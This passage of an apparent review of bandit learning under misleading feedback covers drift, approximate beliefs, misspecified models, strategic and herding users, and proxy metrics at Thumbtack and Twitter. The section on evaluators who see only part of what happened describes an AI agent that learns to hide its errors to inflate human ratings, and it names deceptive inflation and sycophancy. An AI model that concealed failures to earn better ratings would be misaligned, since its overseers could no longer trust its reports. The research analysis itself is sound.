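### Rates that drift

In a second simulation, both response rates fell for 20 days and then rose for 30, with the better design always ahead by 0.01. The learner showed the worse design while rates were high and began trying the better one after rates had fallen. Suppose 900 of the first 1,000 visitors see the worse design, when its rate is 0.20 and the better design's is 0.21. If both rates then fall by 0.05 and the next 1,000 visitors are split evenly, the worse design's overall rate is 0.182 on average and the better one's is 0.168.

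New arms can benefit from drift in the same way. In a third simulation, rates rose by 0.005 a day, and Sweeney and colleagues added exact copies of an existing design after 10, 20 and 30 days. A model that assumed stable rates favoured each new copy because the copy's data came only from later days, when rates were higher.

Widening the intervals does not solve this problem. The model that allowed for variation between days treated the drift as noise and was slow to identify a winner with confidence, so it explored too much instead of too little. A model in which each design drifted separately was still changing its allocation sharply near the end. The most stable model assumed that the designs drift together and estimated the difference between them.

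This early evidence comes from three simulated datasets that Sweeney and colleagues modelled on industry experiments. It shows how these errors arise, but not how often they occur in real tests.

### Beliefs that the learner can only approximate

Learners that use complex models such as neural networks usually cannot compute posterior distributions exactly. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small approximation error can cause linear regret even with two arms and yes-or-no rewards.

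They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the direction of the comparison. The divergence from the exact belief to the approximate one stays small as long as the approximation gives enough probability to the values that are likely under the exact belief. It rises only slightly if the approximation adds a little probability to values that are almost impossible under the exact belief.

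Suppose two articles have click rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and the approximation always moves 1% of the belief about the better article to values below 0.3. The divergence in this direction is only about 0.01. But Thompson sampling draws one of these low values on 1% of visits and shows the worse article on about half of those. It therefore loses about 2,000 clicks per million visits, however much data it has.

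The same kind of error can harm a Bayesian version of the UCB rule far more. At round t, this rule compares the values that the learner believes each article's rate exceeds with probability 1/t. If the approximation places 1% of the probability for the worse article's rate close to 1, that article has the higher value from about round 100, so the learner always shows it from then on. When Huang and colleagues simulated such errors with rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the rule lost 0.4 per round from round 100, 200 or 333 onwards, depending on the size of the error.

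The divergence in the opposite direction is large for both of these errors. Huang and colleagues prove that if the divergence is bounded in both directions, a less optimistic rule that replaces 1/t with roughly 1/√t has regret that grows no faster than √T times a power of log T. That power is at least five, so, ignoring constants, the bound is larger than the number of rounds until T exceeds 10¹⁵ and guarantees little for a real site.

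The simulations with milder errors are more useful. In one set, the approximation mostly behaved as if the learner had seen every observation twice, which made the learner's beliefs too narrow. The less optimistic rule had lower regret than both standard rules, though each result is an average over only ten runs.

### The luckiest of many estimates

A learner can also be overconfident even when every interval is valid on its own. Suppose 100 articles all have a click rate of 0.10, and the site has shown each one 225 times. The standard error of each estimate is 0.02. On average, the highest of the 100 estimates is about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the article that looks best has an estimated click rate of about 0.15.

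Choosing the article with the highest estimate favours articles whose estimates are too high by chance, so the chosen article tends to perform worse than its estimate. This is called the optimiser's curse. The chosen article's interval contains the true value only if none of the 100 estimates is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which has a probability of 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%.

| Number of equally good articles | Average overshoot of the highest estimate | Coverage of that article's 95% interval |
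|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.031 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | Almost 0% |

A learner that keeps updating corrects this error quickly. The next 225 displays of the winning article have a click rate of 0.10 on average, so the article's estimated click rate falls to about 0.125. A site that trains on old data and keeps its choices fixed until the next training run doesn't correct the error before then.

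That site could use a pessimistic rule, which picks the article with the highest lower bound. Suppose it also has an established article with a click rate of 0.12, which it has shown 10,000 times. The highest of the 100 new estimates is almost certain to be above 0.12, so picking the highest estimate nearly always loses 0.02 clicks per visit. If the site subtracts 1.96 standard errors from each estimate, it picks a new article about a third of the time. If it subtracts three, this falls to about 3%.

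The pessimistic rule works here because the established article has much more data. If every article had the same amount of data, the rule would subtract the same amount from every estimate and pick the same article as before. The rule also rejects good new articles. An article with a true click rate of 0.14 and 225 displays would lose to the established one about three-quarters of the time. A learner that used this rule for every choice might never collect the data to correct that mistake, which is why UCB rules use the upper bound while still learning.

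Another remedy is to pull all the estimates towards their average. In this example, the 100 estimates differ by about as much as chance alone would produce, so the site could infer that the articles are nearly equally good. The same kind of adjustment made a seven-day wait sometimes sufficient for one of Sweeney and colleagues' models.

### A wrong model that chooses its own data

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, give an example in which LinUCB can settle into either of two patterns. The two arms have average rewards of 1/2 and 1/12 for every visitor. Each visitor has one feature, x, which is equally likely to be −4 or 1 and has no effect on the reward. LinUCB nevertheless assumes that each arm's reward is θx, a straight line through zero. Guo and Xu ran it 2,500 times, for 10,000 visits each, and made it choose each arm with at least 1% probability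 at every visit.

The fitted slope of an arm depends on which visitors saw it. If most of them had x = 1, the slope is positive, and if most had x = −4, it is negative. Either way, the line predicts the highest reward for the kind of visitor who has already seen the arm most, so LinUCB keeps showing it to them. Early luck decides which arm goes to which visitors. The least-squares formula gives these long-run values:

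| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who mostly see the better arm | x = −4 | x = 1 |
| Slope of the better arm | −0.125 | 0.413 |
| Slope of the worse arm | 0.069 | −0.021 |
| Better arm's predicted reward at x = −4 (truth 0.50) | 0.50 | −1.65 |
| Better arm's predicted reward at x = 1 (truth 0.50) | −0.12 | 0.41 |

In both patterns, half the visitors see the worse arm. LinUCB therefore loses about 0.21 per visit, the same as choosing an arm by coin toss, while a learner that ignored the feature would soon find the better arm. LinUCB's intervals do not reveal this problem. In pattern 1, its interval for the better arm at x = 1 is about −0.125 ± 0.004 after 10,000 visits, but the true value is 0.5.

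In pattern 1, only the forced 1% of choices reveal LinUCB's error. Through them, about 50 visitors with x = 1 see the better arm, and their average reward is close to 0.5 instead of the predicted −0.12. The choices LinUCB prefers don't reveal the error, because the predicted and observed rewards for the better arm at x = −4 are both 0.50.

### Weighting the data after the experiment

Guo and Xu mainly study what an analyst can learn from such data afterwards. Suppose the analyst wants the slope of the straight line through zero that best fits the worse arm's reward over all visitors. The true slope is −0.015. An ordinary estimate approaches 0.069 or −0.021, depending on the pattern, and more data only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

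The first part of their remedy weights each observation by one over the probability with which the learner chose that arm. In pattern 1, about 4,950 visitors with x = 1 and 50 with x = −4 see the worse arm. Weights of 1/0.99 and 1/0.01 make each group count as 5,000 visitors, which matches the full population, and the estimate then approaches −0.015. The analyst needs a record of the probabilities, and a rule that never randomises cannot provide usable ones.

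Weighting removes the bias, but the spread of the estimate still differs between patterns. In pattern 1, the estimate depends heavily on 50 observations with a weight of 100. If noise is the main source of error, the estimate's standard error is nearly four times as large as in pattern 2. Over many runs, the estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal curve, instead of the single normal curve that standard intervals assume.

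Guo and Xu show this mixture, but they do not report how often intervals from LinUCB data contain the true slope. If a run has settled into one pattern, an interval based on that run's standard error might still be nearly right. The evidence is therefore stronger against unweighted intervals than against weighted ones.

The second part of the remedy is to collect the data with a rule whose choice probabilities stabilize over time. The rule can ignore visitor features, or it can use Boltzmann exploration, which chooses each arm with a probability proportional to exp(predicted reward / temperature). Under Boltzmann exploration, a small change in the estimates causes only a small change in the probabilities, whereas LinUCB can switch abruptly from one arm to the other. Guo and Xu prove that the weighted estimates are approximately normal in large samples under both kinds of rule. The first version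 of their paper (Guo and Xu, 2025) required a fixed minimum probability for every arm. The new version allows that minimum to shrink over time, so a learner that ignores features can show poor arms less and less often.

The theorem for Boltzmann exploration applies only at very high temperatures. In the two-arm example, with a minimum probability of 5%, its condition requires a temperature of about 9,000 even without noise. At that temperature, a difference of 1 in predicted reward raises an arm's probability from 50% to only 50.003%, so the learner chooses almost at random.

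Guo and Xu's simulations suggest that the method also works at much lower temperatures. They used a temperature of 1 in five artificial environments, with 2,500 runs each. When the data came from Boltzmann exploration or from random choice, nominal 95% intervals for the best-fitting line covered it between 93% and 95% of the time. When the data came from a rule that ignored features and explored less over time, coverage was slightly low in two environments and the intervals were too wide in another.

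They also built a simulation from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial of phone messages that encourage physical activity. They wanted to estimate how the effect of a message changes when a participant has recently received many others, and gave the learner only a noisy measure of that burden. After 10,000 decisions, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 94.6% and 95.1% of the time under all four rules they tried. The participants' characteristics came from the trial, but the outcomes came from a linear model fitted to it, so the simulation did not test the method on real responses. The method requires the analyst to know how noisy the measure is.

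The best-fitting line can give bad predictions even when its confidence interval is valid. In the two-arm example, the best line for the better arm has a slope of −0.088, so it predicts a reward of −0.09 at x = 1, where the true reward is 0.5. The site would find it more useful to know the reward from always showing that arm, which weighting can estimate without fitting a line. That reward is 0.50, compared with 0.29 for LinUCB.

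### What more data and more caution can fix

Feedback misspecification differs from all these errors because the click data do not contain the information needed to correct it.

| Source of error | Does more data reduce it? | Can the site see it in its click data? | Does a more cautious rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between days | More days do, but more displays per day hardly do | Yes, in the spread of daily rates | Yes, if it estimates that spread |
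| Drifting rates | Not reliably | Yes, in runs of high or low days | Only if it also models the drift |
| Approximate beliefs | Not if the approximation stays equally bad | Sometimes, by comparison with exact beliefs in simple cases | Sometimes |
| Picking the highest estimate | Yes, if the site keeps showing the winner | Yes, its click rate falls after it wins | Yes, if some arms have much more data than others |
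| A wrong model that chooses its own data | Not necessarily | Yes, if the learner randomises enough | Smoother choices and weighting help more than wider intervals |
| Treating clicks as satisfaction | No | No | No |

In the example with the teasing headline, a pessimistic rule still picks article A, because the lower end of A's interval after 10,000 displays is well above B's click rate.

Pessimism can even keep clickbait ahead of newer articles, because a site that maximises clicks has the most data on its most-clicked articles. Suppose a solid new article has a click rate of 0.32 after 225 displays. Its lower bound is about 0.26, which is below A's, so the pessimistic rule keeps showing A even though the new article has a higher observed click rate.

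## Models and simulations of users who do not behave as the learner assumes

In the examples so far, an article's share of glad clicks stayed the same whatever the site had shown before. But users choose which items to try, change their minds with experience, copy other people's ratings and sometimes click to influence their future recommendations. Researchers have modelled each of these habits. A learner that accounts for them can correct some, but not all, of the resulting errors.

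### Ratings from people who chose the item

A travel site that scores each hotel by its average rating treats every rating as an unbiased measure of quality. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, point out that guests also choose hotels for reasons the site cannot see, such as being near a relative, and that these reasons raise their ratings too. In their model, a hotel's value to a guest is its quality plus her private preference and noise. She adds her private preference to the site's score for each hotel, picks the hotel with the highest total, and truthfully reports the value she got.

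In a simple example, two hotels have qualities of 0.7 and 0.5. For each hotel, a guest has a 50% chance of a private reason to stay there, which adds 1 to its value for her. Half of guests have a private reason to stay at only one hotel, and they pick that one. The other half have a reason for both or neither, so they pick the hotel with the higher score.

When the better hotel has the higher score, two-thirds of its guests have a private reason for being there, and its ratings average about 1.37. All of the worse hotel's guests have such a reason, so its ratings average 1.5 and its score overtakes the better hotel's. The worse hotel then attracts the guests with no preference, its ratings fall, and the better hotel regains the higher score.

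In the long run, both averages settle at about 1.39. The site overestimates the better hotel by 0.69 and the worse one by 0.89, and further ratings only narrow its intervals around the same wrong number. The worse hotel has the higher score about 15% of the time, and during those periods half of the arriving guests lose 0.2 each. The average loss is only 0.015 per guest, but it does not shrink over time.

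Schmit and Riquelme prove that regret is linear for any score that converges to the average rating, including versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. Their proof assumes that private reasons are equally likely for every item and that the gap in quality between the two best items is not too large. With 100 items and a 2% chance of a private reason for each, the gap can be as large as 0.86. They also simulated 50 items and 5,000 users with four distributions of private preferences, and regret was linear under all four.

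Another of their simulations shows that good recommendations can produce poor training data. A model trained on ratings of randomly assigned items made nearly perfect recommendations, but one trained on ratings from users who had already received perfect recommendations did little better than no recommendations at all.

A travel site can't assign guests to hotels at random, so Schmit and Riquelme suggest asking guests how the hotel compared with their expectations. A guest's private reason for choosing a hotel affects her expectation and her experience equally, so it cancels out. Her answer equals the hotel's quality minus its score, plus noise, and the site can add the score back to estimate the quality. With unbiased feedback and sufficiently varied tastes, regret grows only logarithmically even if the site never explores on purpose, because some guests always have their own reasons to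 try each hotel. Schmit and Riquelme did not test whether real guests can answer such a question, and their simulated guests see every hotel and accept the scores as accurate.

### Users who are still finding out what they like

Recommender systems often treat an accepted recommendation as a sign that the user likes the item. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who accepts anything that might still turn out to be good. She keeps a confidence interval for each option, much like a UCB learner, and rejects an option only when its whole interval lies below another's. The system sees whether she accepts but not how much she enjoys the result.

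The user's early acceptances reveal very little. Suppose she enjoys option A more than option B by 0.5 on average, and her individual experiences of each vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the system offers both equally often and the average enjoyment she observes for each matches its true mean, she accepts every offer until she has tried each option about 190 times. By then, a learner that treats acceptance as satisfaction would estimate 100% satisfaction for both, with a lower confidence limit of about 90%.

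A learner that knows how the user decides can find her best option, though not how much she enjoys each one. Yao and colleagues propose an algorithm called BAIR, which relies mainly on rejections, since a rejection means she has found something she believes is better. BAIR first recommends each option repeatedly until she rejects it, then moves on to the next, and continues until she has plenty of experience. It then always offers the remaining option with the fewest acceptances and permanently drops any option she rejects, until only one is left, which it returns as her best option.

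The system spends most of its time building up the user's experience. If the user's confidence intervals are as wide as those of a standard UCB rule, an interval misses the true value with probability roughly 1/n after n acceptances. The system therefore needs on the order of 1/δ acceptances to keep the risk of a wrong answer below δ, while a learner that sees the rewards needs only on the order of log(1/δ). Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the first number by ten but the second by only 1.5. Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than order 1/δ with this kind of user.

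They compared BAIR with three algorithms that misinterpret her responses. Track-and-stop treats the responses to each option as independent draws from a fixed distribution. EXP3 does not assume fixed distributions, but it still treats acceptance as the reward. The third algorithm recommends all options equally often and picks the one with the most acceptances. The table shows how often each algorithm found the best option in 1,000 simulated problems, against a target of 99%.

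| Number of options | BAIR | Track-and-stop | EXP3 | Equal recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99.8% | 63% | 82% |
| 5 | 100% | 95.9% | 60% | 70% |
| 20 | 100% | 94.7% | 74% | 48% |
| 100 | 100% | 93.0% | 73% | 13% |

Track-and-stop reached its target only when there were two options. Yao and colleagues explain that inaccurate early responses from the user can lead it to spend most of its time on the wrong options. A version of BAIR that waited for several rejections before dropping an option still reached its targets of 90% and 95% when users departed from the assumed behaviour by making 10% of their decisions at random. But all the users were simulated and otherwise followed the rule that BAIR was designed for, so the comparison provides little evidence about how real people decide.

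*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, requires less knowledge of the user. The system offers two items at a time and sees which one the user picks. She may learn by any method whose errors shrink fast enough. A number γ between 0 and 1/2 measures how slowly she learns or how much she explores, and the system's regret over T rounds is of order T^(1/2 + γ), leaving out logarithms and the number of features. For a million rounds, T^(1/2 + γ) is 1,000 when γ = 0, about 32,000 when γ = 1/4, and a million when γ = 1/2, where her learning fails to converge and regret becomes linear. Slow learning increases regret because when the system neglects some kind of item, the user can't discover that she likes it and keeps turning it down.

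### Helping a person who is also learning

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that helps a person with a bandit problem. The person sees the rewards and is still learning which arm is best, while the robot sees only her choices. Chan and colleagues find that a person who does better alone does not necessarily do better with the robot's help, because that help also depends on how much her choices reveal about the rewards.

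Suppose there are two buttons, which succeed 60% and 40% of the time. Anna presses the same button again after a success and switches after a failure. On her own, she presses the better button in 60% of rounds and succeeds in 52%. But since she repeats each button as often as it succeeds, a robot that knows her rule can work out both success rates. It can then take over and press the better button every round, which raises her success rate to 60%.

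Ben tries each button ten times and then always presses the one that succeeded more often. He picks the better button about 81% of the time, so his long-run success rate averages 56%, which is higher than Anna's. But his choices never change after these trials, so the robot learns nothing more by watching him and cannot improve on his decision.

A robot with the wrong model can still help Anna. If it assumes that people usually press the better button, it will choose correctly, because Anna presses that button more often, though not for the reason the robot assumes. With Ben, the same assumption makes the robot copy his mistake in the 19% of cases where he picked the worse button.

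Other wrong models do more damage. If the robot assumes that Anna switches after a success, it mistakes the worse button for the better one, presses it and lowers her success rate from 52% to 40%. If it assumes that Ben follows Anna's rule, it sees him press one button repeatedly and becomes more certain with every press that this button always succeeds, although its true success rate is at most 60%.

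### Ratings that follow earlier ratings

People tend to give higher ratings to items that others have rated highly, a tendency called herding. *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho, 2019) cites an experiment in which forum posts were more likely to receive upvotes if the platform had added one right after publication. A platform that uses the average rating as its estimate of quality ignores this influence. Whether the platform can learn despite herding depends on what exactly influences people.

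In Tang and Ho's milder model, each rating is positive or negative, and the chance of a positive one depends on the item's quality and its average rating so far. Suppose this chance is

0.25 × quality + 0.75 × average so far.

The average rating can settle only where it equals the quality, so it converges to the truth despite strong herding. But its error after n ratings shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes 16 times as many ratings instead of four. An ordinary confidence interval narrows faster than the error does, which makes the learner overconfident. Tang and Ho's version of UCB uses a bonus that shrinks at the slower rate.

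Herding of this kind can also make the long-run average wrong. If users are generous as well, and the chance of a positive rating is 0.2 + 0.4 × quality + 0.4 × average so far, an item with a quality of 0.4 ends up averaging 0.6. A learner that knows the formula can work backwards from 0.6 to 0.4. If it doesn't know the formula, it overestimates the item but still ranks items correctly in the long run, provided the same formula applies to all of them. Tang and Ho prove that sublinear regret is possible when the platform knows the formula and any change in the average changes the chance of a positive rating by less than the change itself.

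Their other model adds the number of ratings, since people may trust an average of 1,000 ratings more than an average of two. Each user treats her own experience as worth m ratings and combines it with the n earlier ones, so the chance of a positive rating is

(m × quality + n × average so far) / (m + n).

As n grows, the user's own experience counts for less. The average rating still converges, but to a random value that depends heavily on the first few ratings. With m = 2 and a quality of 0.5, the long-run average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After 10,000 ratings, an ordinary 95% interval contains the true quality in only about 2% of runs. If two items have qualities of 0.6 and 0.4 and m is 5, the worse item ends up with the higher average about 24% of the time, however many ratings both receive.

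Looking at the full sequence of ratings does not solve the problem. Tang and Ho show that even an endless sequence contains only finite information about quality, because later ratings mostly repeat earlier ones, so no bandit algorithm can have sublinear regret in this model. They apply the result to police patrols, where officers may stop more people in areas with more reported crime. The reports then cannot reveal the true crime rates, and patrols based on them may be unfair.

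The platform can avoid this result by hiding earlier ratings from some users. For example, it could hide them from the first 1,000 of a million users, then show the rest only the item that its UCB rule chose most often in that period. Tang and Ho prove that this kind of policy has sublinear regret if users who see no earlier ratings report their own experience without bias. They present it as a toy example, and a real platform would have to check that such users' reports are unbiased.

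A platform may also not know how strongly past ratings influence its users. *Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models a rating as a weighted average of the item's past rating and the user's own opinion, with an unknown weight. Suppose a user would give two films 4 and 3 stars on her own, their past ratings are 3 and 4.5, and she weights her opinion and the past rating equally. She then reports 3.5 and 3.75, so a learner that treats her ratings as her own opinions recommends the second film, although she prefers the first.

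Their algorithm, TS-Conf, is a form of Thompson sampling that estimates this weight along with the user's tastes. In simulations with ten items and 50,000 rounds, its regret levelled off, while the regret of LinUCB and ordinary Thompson sampling grew linearly.

The theory behind TS-Conf is weaker than the simulations suggest. Xu and colleagues describe its regret as sublinear, but their bound includes the total error in estimating the weight. If this error does not shrink over time, the bound is linear, and they state in their second theorem that the regret is linear too.

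The simulations also used an easier kind of herding than Tang and Ho's second model. Some took tastes and weights from real ratings on sites such as MovieLens and Yelp, but they generated responses from the assumed formula and kept each item's past rating fixed at its average. New ratings therefore could not influence later ones, so chance differences in early ratings could not grow over time.

### Users who act to shape their recommendations

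A user may skip a song she likes because she does not want a hundred similar ones. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model a user who knows how the platform learns and acts to get the best recommendations in the long run. Unlike a user who gives in to temptation, she passes up something enjoyable now to get better recommendations later.

In the main example, a platform sorts its films into two groups and considers three types of user. Suppose it has 100 horror films and 100 comedies. The first type clicks only on horror, the second only on comedy, and the third on both. Each type clicks on 60% of the films in the groups it likes. The platform updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and recommends films in proportion to the estimated probability that the user will click on them. It also occasionally recommends a random film, which the figures below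 ignore.

One user's taste does not fit these groups. She likes 60 of the horror films and five dark comedies that the platform files with the other comedies. Suppose she clicks on everything she likes. Her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only type, which never clicks on comedies, and her first click on a horror film rules out the comedy-only type. The platform becomes certain that she is the remaining type, which clicks on both genres. It predicts that she will click on 60% of comedies, twelve times the true rate of 5%. More data cannot correct this error, because no other type the platform considers is consistent with her clicks. Half of her recommendations are comedies, and she likes 32.5% of what she sees.

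The user gets better recommendations by never clicking on a comedy. The platform then becomes certain that she is the horror-only type and shows her horror films, 60% of which she likes. Her click rate rises from 32.5% to 60%, so the platform benefits too. Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting a strategic user never gives the platform fewer clicks than a naive one, as long as the platform keeps the same algorithm.

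Suppose the platform changes its algorithm to show toxic films at 1% of their usual rate, and its filter flags the 60 horror films she likes and the 95 comedies she dislikes. The platform's model treats all horror films as equally appealing to her, so it predicts that her click rate will stay at 60%. If she kept clicking only on horror, the rate would fall to about 1.5%. But once the platform starts learning afresh with the filter in place, she can switch to clicking only on the five dark comedies. They will then make up most of her recommendations, and her click rate will be about 84%.

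The platform could not have predicted either outcome from its data from before the change, although its model had predicted her overall click rate perfectly. Cen and colleagues also construct cases in which the platform expects to lose clicks from such a filter but would gain them. They prove more generally that the prediction error can be almost as large as possible even if the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one and the platform's models can describe almost any behaviour. The theorem requires the variance of the platform's payoff to be roughly constant.

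Adding user types does not always help. A new type may match the user's strategic clicks more closely but lead to recommendations she doesn't want. She then has to change her behaviour, and the platform may get fewer clicks. Cen and colleagues find that the platform can predict the effects of its changes much more easily when users are naive, meaning that their behaviour does not depend on the algorithm. They therefore recommend algorithms that give users no reason to act strategically, for example by offering a choice of algorithms or a way to give direct feedback.

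These theorems show only that large errors are possible, and they assume the user knows exactly how the algorithm works. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether real people behave strategically. They recruited 750 participants to use a music player and analysed the data from 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

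Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end of the study, and they behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so these differences must have come from what participants had been told. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they try to influence their recommendations on real platforms. Some said they ignore content they like so that they don't get too much of it.

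The experiment is good evidence that people's behaviour depends on what they believe about an algorithm. It does not show how much this distorts a real platform's estimates, or in which direction. A user who skips a song she enjoys makes the estimate of her preference too low, while one who presses "like" only to support the artist makes it too high.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

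Developers train many AI systems on ratings from human evaluators, who may not see everything the systems do. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, evaluators see part of the system's behaviour, form a belief about the rest, and rate the outcome by its expected value under that belief. The learner treats this rating as the true value.

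If the rating is higher than the true value, the difference is the overestimation error. If it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything a system does,

rating = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Suppose an AI agent has to install a program, and a working installation is worth 1. The evaluators see only the agent's log. If the agent installs the program normally, it succeeds 50% of the time and the log shows whether it did, so the average rating is 0.5. If the agent turns off error messages, it succeeds only 40% of the time because it misses problems it could have fixed, and the log is blank whether or not the installation works. The evaluators believe that 90% of installations with a blank log have worked, so they rate each one 0.9.

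| | True value | Average overestimation | Average underestimation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal installation | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Error messages turned off | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to turn off error messages. More ratings make the learner more certain of its estimate of 0.9, which is more than twice the true value. If the evaluators knew that this agent's silent installations work only 40% of the time, their ratings would be right and the agent would have no reason to hide its errors.

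Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the behaviour with the highest ratings has a lower true value than the best behaviour, it must have a larger average overestimation error, a smaller average underestimation error, or both. This follows from the equation above, because behaviour with a lower true value can earn an equal or higher rating only if its overestimation minus its underestimation is larger.

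A system can earn higher ratings by increasing evaluators' overestimation, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Training may instead lead it to waste effort on proving to evaluators that it did good work, which lowers underestimation. They call this overjustification. The theorem concerns behaviour that is optimal for the ratings, so it does not show how far an actual training run will go in either direction. It also does not cover evaluators who see everything and still prefer answers that flatter them, a preference that can encourage sycophancy in deployed chatbots.

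## Evidence from deployed systems

Measuring how far proxies diverge from outcomes in practice requires data from real users, because simulated users behave as their designers specify. Companies hold most of that data and publish little of it. The most informative published cases concern push notifications, a social media feed and chatbots.

### A proxy that ranked the messages backwards

Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services, uses a bandit learner to choose which version of a push notification to send each user. The company wants conversions, meaning valuable actions such as bookings, within 30 days. Feedback that can take 30 days is too slow for training a learner, so Thumbtack used a signal it could observe on the day of the message.

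*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) compared this signal with conversions in a test that lasted several weeks and assigned about five versions of a message almost uniformly at random. Users with a higher same-day signal were more likely to convert. But messages with a higher average signal tended to have lower conversion rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. A learner that maximised the signal would therefore have favoured messages that converted poorly. The correlation became positive when the signal was measured over a longer period.

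Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox. For example, suppose a company sends a vague message ("You have an update") to 1,000 users and a specific one to another 1,000. Everyone who books opens the app on the same day, but so do many people who don't book.

| Message | Users who book | Users who open the app that day |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 100 | 640 |
| Specific | 300 | 440 |

All 400 people who book open the app, compared with 42.5% of the others, so opening and booking are positively correlated (0.46). Yet the vague message gets more opens, because it attracts 540 curious people who don't book, and only a third as many bookings as the other message. The learner chooses between messages, not users, so it needs a proxy that ranks the messages correctly.

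Lee and colleagues built a synthetic case with five arms and conversion rates from 0.10 to 0.30. The proxy was the conversion plus noise and a bonus, which was largest for the worst arm. The correlation between proxy and conversion was 0.77 across users and −1 across arms. A learner that maximised the proxy would pick the worst arm, whose conversion rate is 50% lower than choosing at random would give and 67% lower than the best arm's. When they gave the largest bonus to the best arm instead, the correlation across users hardly changed (0.80), but the correlation across arms became +1.

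Giving more weight to rare classes, a routine modelling choice, can have the same effect. Lee and colleagues took a public dataset of forest plots with seven types of tree cover and treated each type as an arm. The true reward was whether the chosen type was correct, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence in that type. They then increased the weight the classifier gave to rare types. With the strongest weighting, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across arms was −0.82, and maximising the proxy was 83% less accurate than always guessing the most common type.

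At a milder setting, however, accuracy was 27% below that benchmark even though the correlation across arms was still +0.21. A clearly negative correlation is a good reason to reject a proxy, but the arm that the proxy ranks highest can perform poorly even when the correlation is positive.

### The order of the checks

Lee and colleagues recommend five checks before trusting an estimate of how much a learner will improve results:

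1. **Alignment.** Compare the arms' average proxy values with their average outcomes, and stop if the two rankings are clearly opposed.
2. **Choice of tool.** Compare the best single message, a learner that ignores user features and a learner that uses them. Use a simpler option if it does as well.
3. **Learnability.** Replay the randomised data step by step to see how quickly a learner would improve. In a synthetic test, a signal available on every display taught a learner much faster than an equally accurate one available on 10% of displays.
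4. **Valid intervals.** Account for how little of the data bears on each policy. With five messages assigned at random, a policy's choice matches the message that the user received only about a fifth of the time.
5. **Delay.** Add up the time needed to observe the proxy, enrol users and wait for the final outcomes.

Alignment comes first because a precise estimate of the gain in a proxy is useless if the proxy ranks the arms backwards.

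In the fourth check, Lee and colleagues tested for overconfidence directly by estimating a recommendation policy's click rate from the click logs of ZOZOTOWN, a fashion retailer. One method, which fits a model of clicks and averages its predictions, gave a 95% interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474. This interval was about 20 times narrower than those from methods that reweight the logged clicks, but it did not contain the recorded rate of 0.00420.

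The recorded rate may be too imprecise for that test to be conclusive. If it comes from the same sample of about 10,000 displays, it is based on only 42 clicks and has a margin of error of about ±0.0013, which is much larger than its distance from the interval. The forest data provide a cleaner test because the correct labels are known. On those data, the same method gave an interval of 0.679 to 0.688, but the true value was 0.729.

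### What five arms cannot prove

Of the 120 ways to rank five messages, eight have a correlation of −0.8 or lower with any given ranking, so an unrelated signal would produce a correlation this low about 7% of the time. Lee and colleagues call the Thumbtack case an anecdote and treat the correlation as a warning, since its confidence interval is wide. The only statistically significant result was that conversion rates differed between messages. Lee and colleagues do not report how many conversions were lost by using the same-day signal, and they withhold absolute numbers because the data are confidential.

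Thumbtack later ran another test with a reward chosen using the five checks. LinUCB picked among five messages, with 10% of choices made at random. In the random part of the data, a one-day signal would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. The test did not improve the company's overall results, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the messages being too similar for most of the users who convert.

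The learner's choices did 43% better than random assignment in the one group of users for whom the messages clearly differed, but this finding was exploratory. Thumbtack has not run the decisive experiment, which would randomly assign users to learners trained on either the old or the new reward.

Even a perfect proxy for conversions might not track satisfaction, because customers can regret a booking.

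### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's ranking algorithm by surveying users. The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting a tweet, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

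Participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological selection, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological selection's political tweets. If ratings followed a normal curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time overall, and about 45% of the time among political tweets.

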